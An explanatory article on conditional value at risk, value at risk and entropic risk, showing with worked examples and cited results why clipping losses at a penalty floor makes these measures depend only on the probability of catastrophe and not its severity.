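# Why CVaR and other tail risk measures reduce to the probability of catastrophe when every catastrophe carries the same penalty

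## What are a penalty floor and a tail risk measure?

A tail risk measure is a number that summarizes how bad the worst outcomes of a decision are. Banks and insurers apply such measures to portfolios, and control engineers apply them to physical systems such as storm drains. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of software by trial, error and numerical reward) use them to make agents avoid rare disasters. The best known is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average loss over a worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A penalty floor is a limit on the penalty that a training signal can give, so an accident that injures one person and an accident that kills a thousand can receive the same penalty. With a floor in place, minimizing CVaR is exactly or nearly the same as minimizing the chance of reaching the floor, however bad the outcomes beyond it are.

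### Agents, policies and losses

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a trading program, a robot, or the controller of a water tank. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes a minimal model in which the agent cannot directly see the state of the world. The agent receives an observation, and its policy (the rule by which it chooses) turns that observation into an action. The payoff depends on both the action and the hidden state, so a policy determines only how likely each outcome is.

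The loss L is a number that measures the harm an outcome does. Higher is worse, and reward is −L. For tasks with many steps, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, add up the losses from every step, usually giving later ones less weight, and treat the sum as a single random loss. Each policy has its own loss distribution, and to choose between policies the agent needs a way to reduce each distribution to one number.

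The usual choice is the average. Take a policy whose loss is 0 with probability 0.95, 10 with probability 0.04, and 1,000 with probability 0.01. Its average loss is 10.4, so an agent that considers only averages has no reason to choose between it and a policy that always loses exactly 10.4. A larger disaster raises the average, but its size is multiplied by 0.01, so small reductions in ordinary losses can offset it. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses five test environments for risk-averse agents in which the action with the best average differs from the action with the best CVaR. One is a road network where the fast routes usually bring small losses but carry a small risk of an extreme penalty for a crash. Another is a betting game where aggressive wagers maximize expected growth but sometimes end in bankruptcy.

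Engineers who verify safety have often used a different summary, the probability that something goes wrong. It has the opposite weakness, because the probability of a harmful outcome need not indicate how severe it is, as Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*. A tank that overflows by a centimetre once a year gets the same score as one that floods the town once a year. Tail risk measures are appealing partly because they are meant to reflect both the chance of harm and its size.

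### Value at risk

Fix a tail fraction α, the share of worst outcomes to look at. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss at the edge of that share:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest v such that P(L ≤ v) ≥ 1 − α.

Much of the literature states a confidence level β = 1 − α instead, so that "95% VaR" means α = 5%.

For the policy above, let α = 4%. The loss is 0 or less with probability 0.95, which is below the required 0.96. It is 10 or less with probability 0.99, which is enough. So VaR is 10.

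If the disaster were a hundred times worse, so that the 1% outcome was a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, VaR would still be 10, because it depends on where the tail begins and not on the size of the losses beyond that point. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a very serious shortcoming, since VaR cannot distinguish a tail in which losses are only a little worse than the threshold from one in which they are overwhelming. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the practical example of "naked" option positions, which carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss that a limit on VaR may not capture at all. In Simeone's terms, a VaR guarantee limits how often failure happens but gives no information about how severe it is.

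### Conditional value at risk

CVaR averages over the tail instead of reporting its edge. One way to write it is as the average of VaR over all tail fractions smaller than α:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) contrasts VaR and CVaR by what each measures in the worst α share of cases. VaR is the smallest loss among them, and CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the expected loss among them.

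In the example, the worst 4% of outcomes consists of the 1% disaster plus three of the four percentage points at which the loss is 10. That gives

CVaR = (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.04 = 257.5.

With the disaster at 100,000, the same sum gives a CVaR of 25,007.5. VaR is unchanged, while CVaR has risen almost a hundredfold. This difference is the standard argument for preferring CVaR and explains why it is used in safety work. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, say it is used in safety-critical applications to prevent rare, catastrophic events.

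When losses vary continuously, CVaR is the average loss given that the loss is at least VaR. This definition fails in the example because VaR is 10, and only part of the lump of probability at 10 belongs in the tail. Averaging every outcome of 10 or more gives 208, which is too low because it includes 5% of the distribution instead of 4%. The correct figure lies between that and 1,000, the average of the outcomes strictly above 10, which make up just 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe the remedy as splitting the "atom" of probability at VaR and counting only as much of it as is needed to fill the tail.

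The shortcut causes worse problems than a small numerical error. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, construct a case in which a naive formula gives a worse tail average as the tail widens to include better outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that only the careful definition guarantees, for every distribution, that the combined risk of two portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. A penalty floor makes the issue unavoidable because it assigns every large loss the same value, which creates a lump of probability at that value.

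There is a second formula for CVaR, and it is the one that most optimization methods build on:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α },

where (L − t)₊ means L − t when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved it for continuous losses, and their 2002 paper extended it to distributions with lumps.

We can think of t as a reserve set aside in advance. Each unit of reserve costs 1, and each unit of loss beyond the reserve costs 1/α, which is 25 when α is 4%. Raising the reserve is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of exceeding it is more than 4%. In the example, that chance is 5% for any reserve from 0 up to 10, so an extra unit saves 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 on average, more than its cost of 1. From 10 onwards the chance is 1%, and an extra unit saves only 0.25. The best reserve is therefore 10, which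 is VaR, and the expected total cost is 10 + 25 × 0.01 × 990 = 257.5, which is CVaR.

An optimizer can therefore adjust the policy and t together without finding VaR first. If a portfolio's loss is linear in its holdings and the list of scenarios is finite, the problem becomes a linear program.

Because CVaR depends on the far tail, only a small part of the data determines its estimate. With 1,000 simulated runs and α = 1%, the estimate rests on the ten worst runs. Because such data are scarce, Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit a statistical model to the large losses and extrapolate beyond them. Sarykalin and colleagues argue that if the model of the tail is poor, a measure that ignores the tail, such as VaR, can be more stable and can even perform better on new data. CVaR's advantage over VaR therefore depends on the extreme losses fed into it being roughly right.

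### Entropic risk

Entropic risk has no cut-off share of outcomes. It uses the whole distribution and weights large losses exponentially:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θL)], with θ > 0.

The parameter θ sets the degree of risk aversion. *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) notes that entropic risk tends to the average loss as θ goes to 0 and to the worst possible loss as θ goes to infinity. The idea comes from expected utility theory. For an agent whose dislike of losses grows exponentially with their size, entropic risk is the certain loss that would be as bad as the gamble. Howard and Matheson studied sequential decisions under this criterion in 1972.

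With θ = 0.001, the running example has an entropic risk of about 17.4, not far above its average loss of 10.4. If the disaster's loss rises to 100,000, the entropic risk rises to about 95,395, nearly the whole loss, even though the disaster still has only a 1% chance. Entropic risk can grow much faster than CVaR, which grows in proportion to the disaster's loss.

That makes entropic risk a strong candidate for anyone worried about severity, but Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, observe that it is hard to give θ a precise meaning. This limits its use where a system has to meet a specific safety requirement. With CVaR, an engineer can explain "the worst 4% of cases" to a regulator. Entropic risk also lacks some of the formal properties that make CVaR a "coherent" measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic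 Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that authors use different sign conventions for its parameter, so formulas from different papers need care.

### The penalty floor

All the figures so far assume that the measure receives the true loss. Suppose instead that the training signal has a largest penalty, M, and records every loss of M or more as M. Then the agent learns from the clipped loss,

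min(L, M).

The word "floor" refers to reward, which cannot fall below −M. Here, a catastrophe is any outcome whose true loss is M or more, and its severity, S, is that loss before clipping. Theorists commonly assume bounded costs for technical reasons, and a bound above every loss that could occur leaves the distribution unchanged. A bound discards information when real outcomes have losses greater than M, as they do under some signals in actual use.

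With a penalty floor at M = 10, the losses of 10 and 1,000 in the running example both count as 10. The clipped loss is therefore 0 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05. The tail covers only the worst 4% of outcomes, so every loss in it is 10, and CVaR is 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev state as a corollary that CVaR, VaR and the maximum loss are equal when the probability of the highest loss exceeds the tail's probability.

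If the disaster again becomes a hundred times worse, the clipped distribution does not change, so CVaR and VaR both stay at 10. Entropic risk, which had reacted more strongly than the other measures, does not change either.

| Measure | Worst loss 1,000 | Worst loss 100,000 | Either one, clipped at M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.4 | 1,000.4 | 0.5 |
| VaR (α = 4%) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR (α = 4%) | 257.5 | 25,007.5 | 10 |
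| Entropic risk (θ = 0.001) | about 17.4 | about 95,395 | about 0.5 |

The example depends to some extent on its very low floor of 10. With M = 100, only the 1% outcome reaches the floor, and the CVaR of the clipped loss is 32.5, clearly above VaR. A higher floor therefore restores some difference between CVaR and VaR, but CVaR still doesn't depend on how far past the floor a disaster goes. It is 32.5 whether the disaster's true loss is 1,000 or 100,000.

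The CVaR of a clipped loss still differs from one policy to another, so an agent can minimize it, but it no longer measures how severe the worst outcomes are. What does it measure instead, and is the answer the same for VaR and entropic risk?

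## Why do VaR, CVaR and entropic risk all reduce to the probability of catastrophe?

With a floor in place, a risk measure mostly depends on how likely a policy is to reach the floor. This is easiest to show when only a catastrophe causes any loss, so every run ends with a clipped loss of either 0 or M. Since M is the same for every policy, the loss distributions of two policies can differ only in p, the probability of a catastrophe, and any number computed from the loss distribution must be a function of p. The measures differ in the shape of that function, which determines which policies tie.

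### The two-outcome case

The average loss is p × M + (1 − p) × 0, or pM.

The loss is 0 with probability 1 − p. If p is at most α, this probability meets the required 1 − α, so VaR is 0. If p exceeds α, VaR is M. VaR therefore depends only on whether the probability of catastrophe exceeds α.

For CVaR, take the formula with a reserve t set aside in advance. For any t between 0 and M, the expected total cost is

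t + p(M − t)/α = pM/α + t(1 − p/α),

which is a straight line in t. If p is below α the line slopes upwards, so the cheapest reserve is 0 and the cost is pM/α. If p is above α the line slopes downwards, so the cheapest reserve is M and the cost is M. Reserves below 0 or above M only cost more. Hence

CVaR_α = M × min(p/α, 1).

Looking at the tail directly gives the same answer. When p is below α, the worst α share of outcomes contains every catastrophe plus some zeros, and its average is pM/α. When p is at least α, the tail contains nothing but catastrophes. This second case is saturation: CVaR equals M, and no change to the policy alters it unless the change brings p below α. (An agent that learns by trial and error can then lose its learning signal altogether.)

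*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), a paper on planning when the probabilities themselves are uncertain, derives the counterparts of these formulas for an agent that earns a fixed reward with some probability and nothing otherwise. It proves that the average, CVaR and entropic risk never fall as the probability of the reward rises.

Simeone explains that CVaR is also the worst average an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the hidden states, if no state can become more than 1/α times as likely as before. This limit gives another explanation of the factor 1/α. With two outcomes, the adversary does best by shifting as much probability as possible onto catastrophes, which raises their chance from p to p/α, or to 1 if p/α is larger than 1. Which catastrophes receive the extra probability doesn't matter, because they all carry the same penalty M.

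Entropic risk needs the expectation of exp(θ × loss). The exponential is 1 when the loss is 0 and exp(θM) when it is M, so the expectation is 1 − p + p exp(θM), and entropic risk is

(1/θ) log(1 + p(exp(θM) − 1)).

This rises with p everywhere and has no flat stretch, so two policies tie only if their catastrophe probabilities are equal.

VaR and CVaR both belong to a larger family, the distortion risk measures. Such a measure takes the chance that the loss exceeds each level t, passes that chance through a function g, and adds up the results over all levels. For a loss that is never negative, this is

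∫₀^∞ g(P(L > t)) dt.

*Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) allows g to be any non-decreasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, even one that does not make the agent risk-averse. With two outcomes, the chance of exceeding t is p for t from 0 up to M and 0 after that. The integral is the area of a rectangle with width M and height g(p), so every distortion measure equals M × g(p). *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) gives g for VaR and CVaR. For VaR, g is 0 up to α and 1 beyond it. For CVaR, g rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to α, then stays at 1. Replacing CVaR with a more elaborate distortion changes the shape of g, but p is still the only input.

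With M = 100, α = 5% and θ = 0.05, the formulas give these values:

| Catastrophe probability p | Average | VaR | CVaR | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 11.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 20 | 18.1 |
| 3% | 3 | 0 | 60 | 33.8 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 100 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 100 | 55.1 |

The values in each column never decrease from one row to the next. VaR takes only two values, CVaR is the same at 5% and 10%, and the other two columns have a different value in every row.

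The CVaR column is also 20 times the average column until it reaches the floor. Below saturation, pM/α is exactly what a risk-neutral agent, one that considers only averages, would calculate if the penalty were M/α instead of M. If the agent only compares policies by their CVaR, multiplying every score by 20 doesn't change its choices. The factor matters when the designer adds CVaR to something else, such as an operating cost, because catastrophes then count for more relative to that cost. But the designer could get the same agent by using the ordinary average and setting the penalty at 2,000.

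*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves more generally that if a non-negative loss is 0 with probability at least 1 − α, its CVaR equals its average divided by α. This lemma does not require a floor. Without clipping, and with p no greater than α, CVaR is p × E[S]/α, where E[S] is the average severity of a catastrophe. Clipping replaces E[S] with M, so CVaR no longer depends on how severe catastrophes are.

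### The general reason

The formulas agree because first-order stochastic dominance can rank any two policies whose losses share the same two possible values. One random loss is worse than another in this sense if it is at least as likely to exceed t for every level t. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. One may exceed a loss of 10 more often while the other exceeds a loss of 1,000 more often, and different risk measures can then reasonably give different answers. If the loss can only be 0 or M, the chance of exceeding t is the probability of catastrophe, p, at every level from 0 to just below M. The policy with the larger p is worse at all of those levels, so the measures cannot rank the two policies in opposite orders.

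Any risk measure that is law-invariant and monotone is a non-decreasing function of the catastrophe probability p. Law invariance means that the measure depends only on the distribution of the loss. Monotonicity means that a loss that is at least as large in every state never gets a lower score. Suppose two policies have catastrophe probabilities p₁ < p₂. We can draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and define two losses, one that equals M when U is below p₁ and one that equals M when U is below p₂, with both equal to 0 otherwise. These losses have the same distributions as those of the two policies, and the second is M whenever the first is. By monotonicity, the second loss scores at least as high as the first. By law invariance, each policy gets the same score as its constructed loss, so the policy with probability p₂ also scores at least as high as the one with p₁.

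*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) uses this kind of construction to prove that any law-invariant, monotone risk measure respects stochastic dominance, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) considers monotone measures for which adding a sure amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk, and states that such a measure is law-invariant if and only if it respects dominance. The measures in common use all respect dominance. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show this for the average, VaR and CVaR, and *Systemic Risk* (2019) states it for distortion measures with any choice of g.

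The argument applies to only one loss distribution at a time. The same restriction appears in a closely related result about language models, in Davis and Recht (2025), *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, several popular training algorithms maximize an increasing function of the probability of answering correctly. For rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers, the function is close to a logarithm. For GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rescales rewards by their spread, it is close to the arcsine of the square root. With a single question, maximizing any of these functions is the same as maximizing the probability itself. With many questions, the algorithm applies the function to each question's probability and averages the results, and Davis and Recht say that the practical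 effect of the function's shape is then hard to guess. They add that the shape would not matter for a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly.

When a designer applies a risk measure to each task separately, the result still depends only on how often the agent fails on each task, because every failure carries the same penalty. Suppose an agent has two equally common tasks, with M = 100 and α = 5%. Policy A never fails on the first task and fails 10% of the time on the second, while policy B fails 4% of the time on both. Averaging the two tasks' CVaRs gives 50 for A and 80 for B, so the agent chooses A, even though A fails 5% of the time overall and B fails 4%. A single CVaR over all runs pooled together gives 100 for A and 80 for B, so the agent chooses B.

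### The same result in classification

Machine learning researchers had already proved versions of this result in a setting without agents or catastrophes. A classifier is a program that assigns labels, for instance to images. Researchers usually score it with the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Every mistake adds the same loss, just as every catastrophe carries the same penalty under a floor, and the average loss is the error rate. In the notation here, M is 1 and p is the error rate.

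Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied a method meant to prepare classifiers for data unlike the training data. An adversary reweights the training examples, within a limit on how far the new distribution may be from the old one, and the classifier minimizes its error on the worst reweighting. They proved that as long as a classifier's worst-case error is below 1, it has a lower worst-case error than another classifier exactly when it has a lower ordinary error. If its worst-case error is 1, every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error also has a worst-case error of 1, which is the same kind of tie that saturation produces. Minimizing worst-case error therefore selects the same classifier that ordinary training aims to find.

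The zero-one loss gives an optimizer no slope to follow, so people train classifiers on smooth substitutes, such as cross-entropy, that grow as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues also showed that if the classifier can be any function and the learner knows the true distribution, the robust method with a standard smooth loss still has a solution whose predictions match those of the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, and the result describes an ideal limit more than any particular trained network.

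Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved the corresponding result for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. They studied CVaR because they hoped that minimizing it would help groups of examples on which a classifier does badly. Their proof uses the closed form derived above with M = 1, where the CVaR of the zero-one loss is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. Any classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR. If that lowest error rate is below α, the classifiers with the lowest CVaR are exactly those with the lowest error rate.

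Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, gave the phenomenon its name and extended it a good deal further. The simplest case is the expected value of any fixed function f of the loss, which includes every expected-utility agent. With a zero-one loss this expectation is f(0) + p(f(1) − f(0)), so however steeply f rises, the agent either minimizes p or, if f(1) is below f(0), maximizes it. Holland also covers quantiles such as VaR, and a broad class of measures that have the form

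min over t of { t + E[ρ(L − t)] }.

Setting ρ(u) = max(0, u)/α gives CVaR, and setting ρ(u) = (exp(θu) − 1)/θ gives entropic risk. For any fixed t, the expression in braces equals t + ρ(−t) + p(ρ(1 − t) − ρ(−t)). If ρ never decreases, neither this expression nor its minimum over t falls as p rises. If ρ is strictly increasing, as it is for entropic risk, the policies that minimize the measure are exactly those that minimize p. For CVaR, ρ is flat below zero, so policies with different values of p can tie.

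An agent can minimize the measure without minimizing p only when policies with different values of p tie. Such ties are widespread under VaR, because every policy with p at most α scores 0. When α is 5%, an agent minimizing VaR has no reason to reduce p from 4% to 0.01%. Under CVaR, ties arise only from saturation. Holland shows that if every available classifier has an error rate above α, they all have the same CVaR and so are all optimal. If every error rate is at or below α, no classifier minimizes CVaR without also minimizing the error rate. Zhai and colleagues give a condition that is easier to meet, since it requires only one classifier with an error rate below α.

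These theorems are about classification error, but they also apply to an agent with a penalty floor because their proofs rely only on the loss taking two values. The argument depends only on the resulting distribution of losses, so it holds even though a policy, unlike a classifier, influences which situations it meets.

Zhai and colleagues found a way around their own result. They let the classifier pick at random among several models and scored each example by its average loss over that random choice, which can fall between 0 and 1 even though each model's loss is either 0 or 1. Suppose five models are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of the five are right on every example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%, because its mistakes fill the tail. Picking uniformly among the five gives a loss of at most 0.2 on any example, so the CVaR falls to 0.2, while the average accuracy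 is still 90%.

Randomizing between policies doesn't help an agent whose training signal records what actually happened in each run. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its loss is still either 0 or M, and its p is halfway between theirs. With α = 5%, if one policy never fails and the other fails 20% of the time, the mixture fails 10% of the time and has a CVaR of M, although the average of the two policies' CVaRs is only M/2. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give a similar example in a sequential decision problem and conclude that mixing strategies can make CVaR strictly worse than the average of the strategies' separate CVaRs. Randomizing helps only if the designer averages over the agent's coin tosses before calculating the tail risk.

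### Measures that are not monotone

Some measures of spread fall outside the argument because they are not monotone. If the loss is M with probability p and zero otherwise, its variance is M²p(1 − p), which is zero both when catastrophe never happens and when it always does. An agent that minimized only variance could therefore choose certain catastrophe. Adding the average loss only partly fixes this. The sum pM + λM²p(1 − p), where λ sets the weight on variance, always rises with p while p is below one half, but if λM is greater than 1, it falls as p approaches 1. In its result on this measure, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* uses a reward small enough to prevent that fall.

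Holland's example is the variantile, a lopsided version of the variance that weights deviations above and below a central point differently, with a parameter τ between 0 and 1. For a zero-one loss his formula simplifies to

2τ(1 − τ)p(1 − p) / [(1 − τ)(1 − p) + τp].

This curve rises from zero and then returns to zero, so the available policy with the lowest value is always the one with the lowest or the highest p. With τ = 0.9, the peak is at p = 25%. An agent minimizing the variantile would choose a policy that fails 1% of the time over one that fails 10% of the time, but it would also choose one that fails 99% of the time over one that fails 30% of the time. The exception is therefore mostly theoretical for rare catastrophes, and it changes only the direction of the dependence on p, since the severity of the catastrophes still has no effect.

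Monotonicity matters for two-valued losses because failures can be nested, meaning that one policy fails in some of the situations where another fails and in no others. The construction with U produces nested failures, which is why monotonicity and law invariance together are enough to reduce these risk measures to the probability of catastrophe. Holland overlooks this case when he also remarks that monotonicity means very little for two-valued losses, on the grounds that one such loss can be less than or equal to another in every case only if the two are identical or one is always 0 and the other always 1.

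### An experiment with image classifiers

Holland supplemented the theorems with an experiment on four standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN. He trained neural networks from scratch under five criteria. CVaR, entropic risk and a version of the adversarial reweighting method were monotone. The other two, Flooding and SoftAD, push the training loss back up when it falls too low. In each of five trials, Holland tried ten settings for each criterion and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data.

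Test accuracy was essentially the same under all five methods. For entropic risk, the selected setting was zero risk aversion, which is ordinary averaging, in every trial on every dataset. For the reweighting method, it was also zero in every trial on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST. For CVaR, the selected tail averaged between 54% and 86% of the examples. But Flooding and SoftAD tended to reach a much lower average cross-entropy on test data than the monotone criteria.

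This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the theorems. The networks trained on cross-entropy, which takes many values, and the selection step was designed to favor accuracy, so settings that sacrificed accuracy for a better tail were unlikely to be selected. The experiment does show that when the final score counts mistakes regardless of their size, a search over degrees of risk aversion tends to end near zero.

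A small constructed example in the same paper shows that a graded loss can change how a risk measure ranks two classifiers. The first classifier is right on two common kinds of point and wrong, with high confidence, on a rare kind. The second is right only on the rare kind, and its confidence is moderate. Under the logistic loss, which grows with the confidence of a mistake, the largest loss is about 4.0 for the first classifier and about 2.1 for the second. A measure that gives enough weight to the worst case therefore ranks the second classifier as better, even though it is wrong more often. Under a zero-one loss, the second classifier cannot score strictly better on any monotone and law-invariant measure.

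### When ordinary losses vary

Below M, a floor leaves the losses graded. Real tasks have delays, fuel costs and small overflows as well as catastrophes, and these ordinary losses pass through clipping unchanged. When p is below α, the average over the tail splits into two pieces. In the very worst share p of outcomes every loss is M. In the remaining share, α − p, the losses are ordinary. If m is the average of that next-worst share, then

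CVaR_α = (1/α) [pM + (α − p)m].

*Expected Shortfall*, a second paper by Acerbi and Tasche, estimates CVaR by sorting the outcomes and averaging the worst ones. If each catastrophe has a loss of M = 100 and α = 5%, the CVaR of a policy run 1,000 times is the average loss of its 50 worst runs. Policy C has 10 catastrophes (p = 1%), and its next 40 worst runs have an average loss of 20, so its CVaR is (10 × 100 + 40 × 20)/50 = 36. Policy D has only 5 catastrophes (p = 0.5%), but its next 45 worst runs have an average loss of 40, so its CVaR is (5 × 100 + 45 × 40)/50 = 46. An agent minimizing CVaR chooses C, although C has twice as many catastrophes. CVaR therefore reduces only approximately to the probability of catastrophe when the tail also includes smaller losses.

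How approximate depends on the size of the ordinary losses relative to the floor. Suppose that no ordinary loss exceeds b, and compare two policies with catastrophe probabilities p₁ < p₂, both below α. The policy with the lower probability is certain to have the lower CVaR if

(p₂ − p₁)M > (α − p₁)b.

For D and C, this requires b to be less than about 11. If ordinary losses always stay below that, the policy with half as many catastrophes always ranks better. If they can reach 20 or 40, this is no longer guaranteed. The risk measures therefore come closest to reducing to the probability of catastrophe when the floor is far above everything else the agent can lose and the policies being compared have clearly different catastrophe probabilities.

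Variation in ordinary losses makes the result inexact only if the distribution of those losses differs between policies. If every policy has the same distribution of losses in the runs without a catastrophe, raising p makes the clipped loss at least as likely to exceed every level below M. The policies then fall into a single order of dominance again, and the earlier argument applies unchanged.

Of the three measures, VaR follows p least closely. When p is below α, VaR is the ordinary loss at the edge of the tail, and catastrophes affect it only by filling part of the tail beyond that edge. Suppose that, apart from catastrophes, the worst 6% of runs contain only losses of 20 under C and only losses of 40 under D. The edge of the 5% tail then falls among those losses, so VaR is 20 for C and 40 for D. Replacing half of C's catastrophes with losses of 20 would halve its p but leave its VaR at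 20.

Entropic risk can go the other way and follow p more closely than CVaR does. Let the next-worst losses again be exactly 20 under C and exactly 40 under D, but let the other 95% of runs cost nothing. With θ = 0.2, the exponential of a catastrophic loss is exp(20), or about 485 million, while the exponential of a loss of 40 is about 3,000. The catastrophes contribute almost the whole expectation, so entropic risk is very nearly

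M + (log p)/θ,

and the ordinary losses have practically disappeared from it. The result is about 77.0 for C and 73.5 for D, so this agent chooses D. The difference of about 3.5 is (log 2)/θ, because C's catastrophes are twice as likely. With θ below about 0.023 the ordinary losses count for enough to reverse the choice. The approximation needs θM to be well above log(1/p), which is 4.6 when p is 1%.

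Under a floor, raising θ gives every catastrophe the same extra weight relative to ordinary losses, so the agent moves closer to minimizing p alone. A designer therefore cannot raise θ to give larger disasters more weight than smaller ones. As θ goes to infinity, entropic risk becomes the worst possible loss, which is M for every policy with any chance of catastrophe, so even the size of that chance no longer matters.

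The reduction to p also fails when later losses are discounted. At 1% per step, for example, a catastrophe at step 100 adds only about 0.37M to the discounted total, while one at the first step adds nearly all of M. A tail measure of that total can therefore depend on when catastrophes happen as well as on p, and an agent may accept a somewhat higher p to postpone them.

None of these departures depends on how bad a catastrophe is. When the policies do not differ in their ordinary losses, the agent minimizes p exactly, apart from the ties that VaR and CVaR allow. Otherwise it does so only approximately, and the quality of the approximation depends on M, α and the measure. Severity above the floor, however, has no effect on any function of the clipped loss, because two true losses that differ only above M have the same min(L, M). This holds even for measures that are not monotone or not law-invariant.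 A designer can therefore change how closely the agent's choices follow p by choosing another measure or making ordinary losses more varied, but cannot make those choices depend on S.

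## When does the agent choose a rarer but far worse disaster?

Ignoring severity is a problem when an agent can make catastrophes rarer only by making them worse, but not when the policy with the fewest catastrophes also has the mildest ones. For example, suppose M = 100 and α = 5%, and the agent has two options that have zero loss unless a catastrophe happens. Option A has a 2% chance of a loss of 100, and option B has a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000.

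With the floor, both catastrophes count as a loss of 100, so the clipped CVaR, pM/α, is 40 for A and 20 for B, and the agent chooses B. With the true losses, the CVaR, which is the measure the designer chose, is still 40 for A but 0.01 × 10,000 / 0.05 = 2,000 for B, fifty times as high.

| Measure | A (clipped and true) | B, clipped | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| VaR (α = 5%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
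| CVaR (α = 5%) | 40 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Entropic risk (θ = 0.05) | about 27.5 | about 18.1 | about 9,908 |

An agent that minimizes average loss makes the same mistake. An agent that minimizes VaR is indifferent between the options, with or without the floor. The floor affects entropic risk the most. With true losses, an agent that minimizes entropic risk treats B's 1% chance of disaster as almost equivalent to losing 10,000 for certain, but with clipped losses it ranks B as the safer option.

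### How much worse can the chosen disaster be?

Write p_A and p_B for the two catastrophe probabilities, both below α, and S_A and S_B for the two severities. The clipped CVaRs are p_A M/α and p_B M/α, so the agent prefers B whenever p_A is larger than p_B. The true CVaRs are p_A S_A/α and p_B S_B/α, so A is really the better option whenever p_A S_A is smaller than p_B S_B. Both are true exactly when

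1 < p_A/p_B < S_B/S_A.

The agent wrongly chooses B when B is rarer than A, but by a smaller factor than it is worse. In the example, p_A/p_B is 2 and S_B/S_A is 100. The agent chooses B whenever B's probability is below 2%, but B is the better choice only below 0.02%, so the agent chooses wrongly anywhere in between. Since α and M cancel, the condition is the same for an agent that minimizes the average. If the severity of each option's catastrophes varies, the average severities replace S_A and S_B.

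For entropic risk, the upper limit is (exp(θS_B) − 1)/(exp(θS_A) − 1) instead of S_B/S_A. With θ = 0.05, this is roughly 10^215. A designer whose preferences match entropic risk would therefore not accept B for any realistic reduction in probability, while the agent trained on clipped losses accepts it for any reduction.

In the example, mistakenly choosing B over A raises the true CVaR by (p_B S_B − p_A S_A)/α = 1,960. If B's disaster were a loss of a million, the increase would be 199,960, but B's clipped CVaR would still be 20. The increase has no upper limit because the true CVaR depends on S_B and the agent's calculation does not. The agent would choose B even if its disaster were only slightly less likely than A's. At a probability of 1.99%, B's clipped CVaR would be 39.8, and the agent would still prefer it to A.

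Adjusting the risk measure never gives the agent a reason to choose A. At α = 1.5%, catastrophes fill A's whole tail, and the clipped CVaR is 100 for A and about 66.7 for B, so the agent still chooses B. At α = 1% or less, both are 100 and the agent is indifferent. Clipped entropic risk always rises with p, so the agent chooses B, which has the lower p, at every θ.

VaR can produce this error even without a floor, because it ignores the size of losses beyond the edge of the tail. With α = 1.5% and true losses, VaR is 100 for A and 0 for B.

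### An agent that stops when its budget runs out

A penalty floor can also arise when nobody has written a limit into the reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and can earn nothing more. It can't owe anything either, so an outcome with reward R changes the budget by

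max(−b, R).

The current budget therefore acts as the floor M, which moves as the agent gains and loses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes its average total reward, with no preference for or against risk. They split the value of a policy into two terms. The first, which they call the limited-liability term, is the average clipped reward of the next step. It encourages gambles because the agent doesn't bear losses beyond its budget. The second, the survival term, is the value of future rewards weighted by the chance of still having a budget to earn them with, and it encourages caution.

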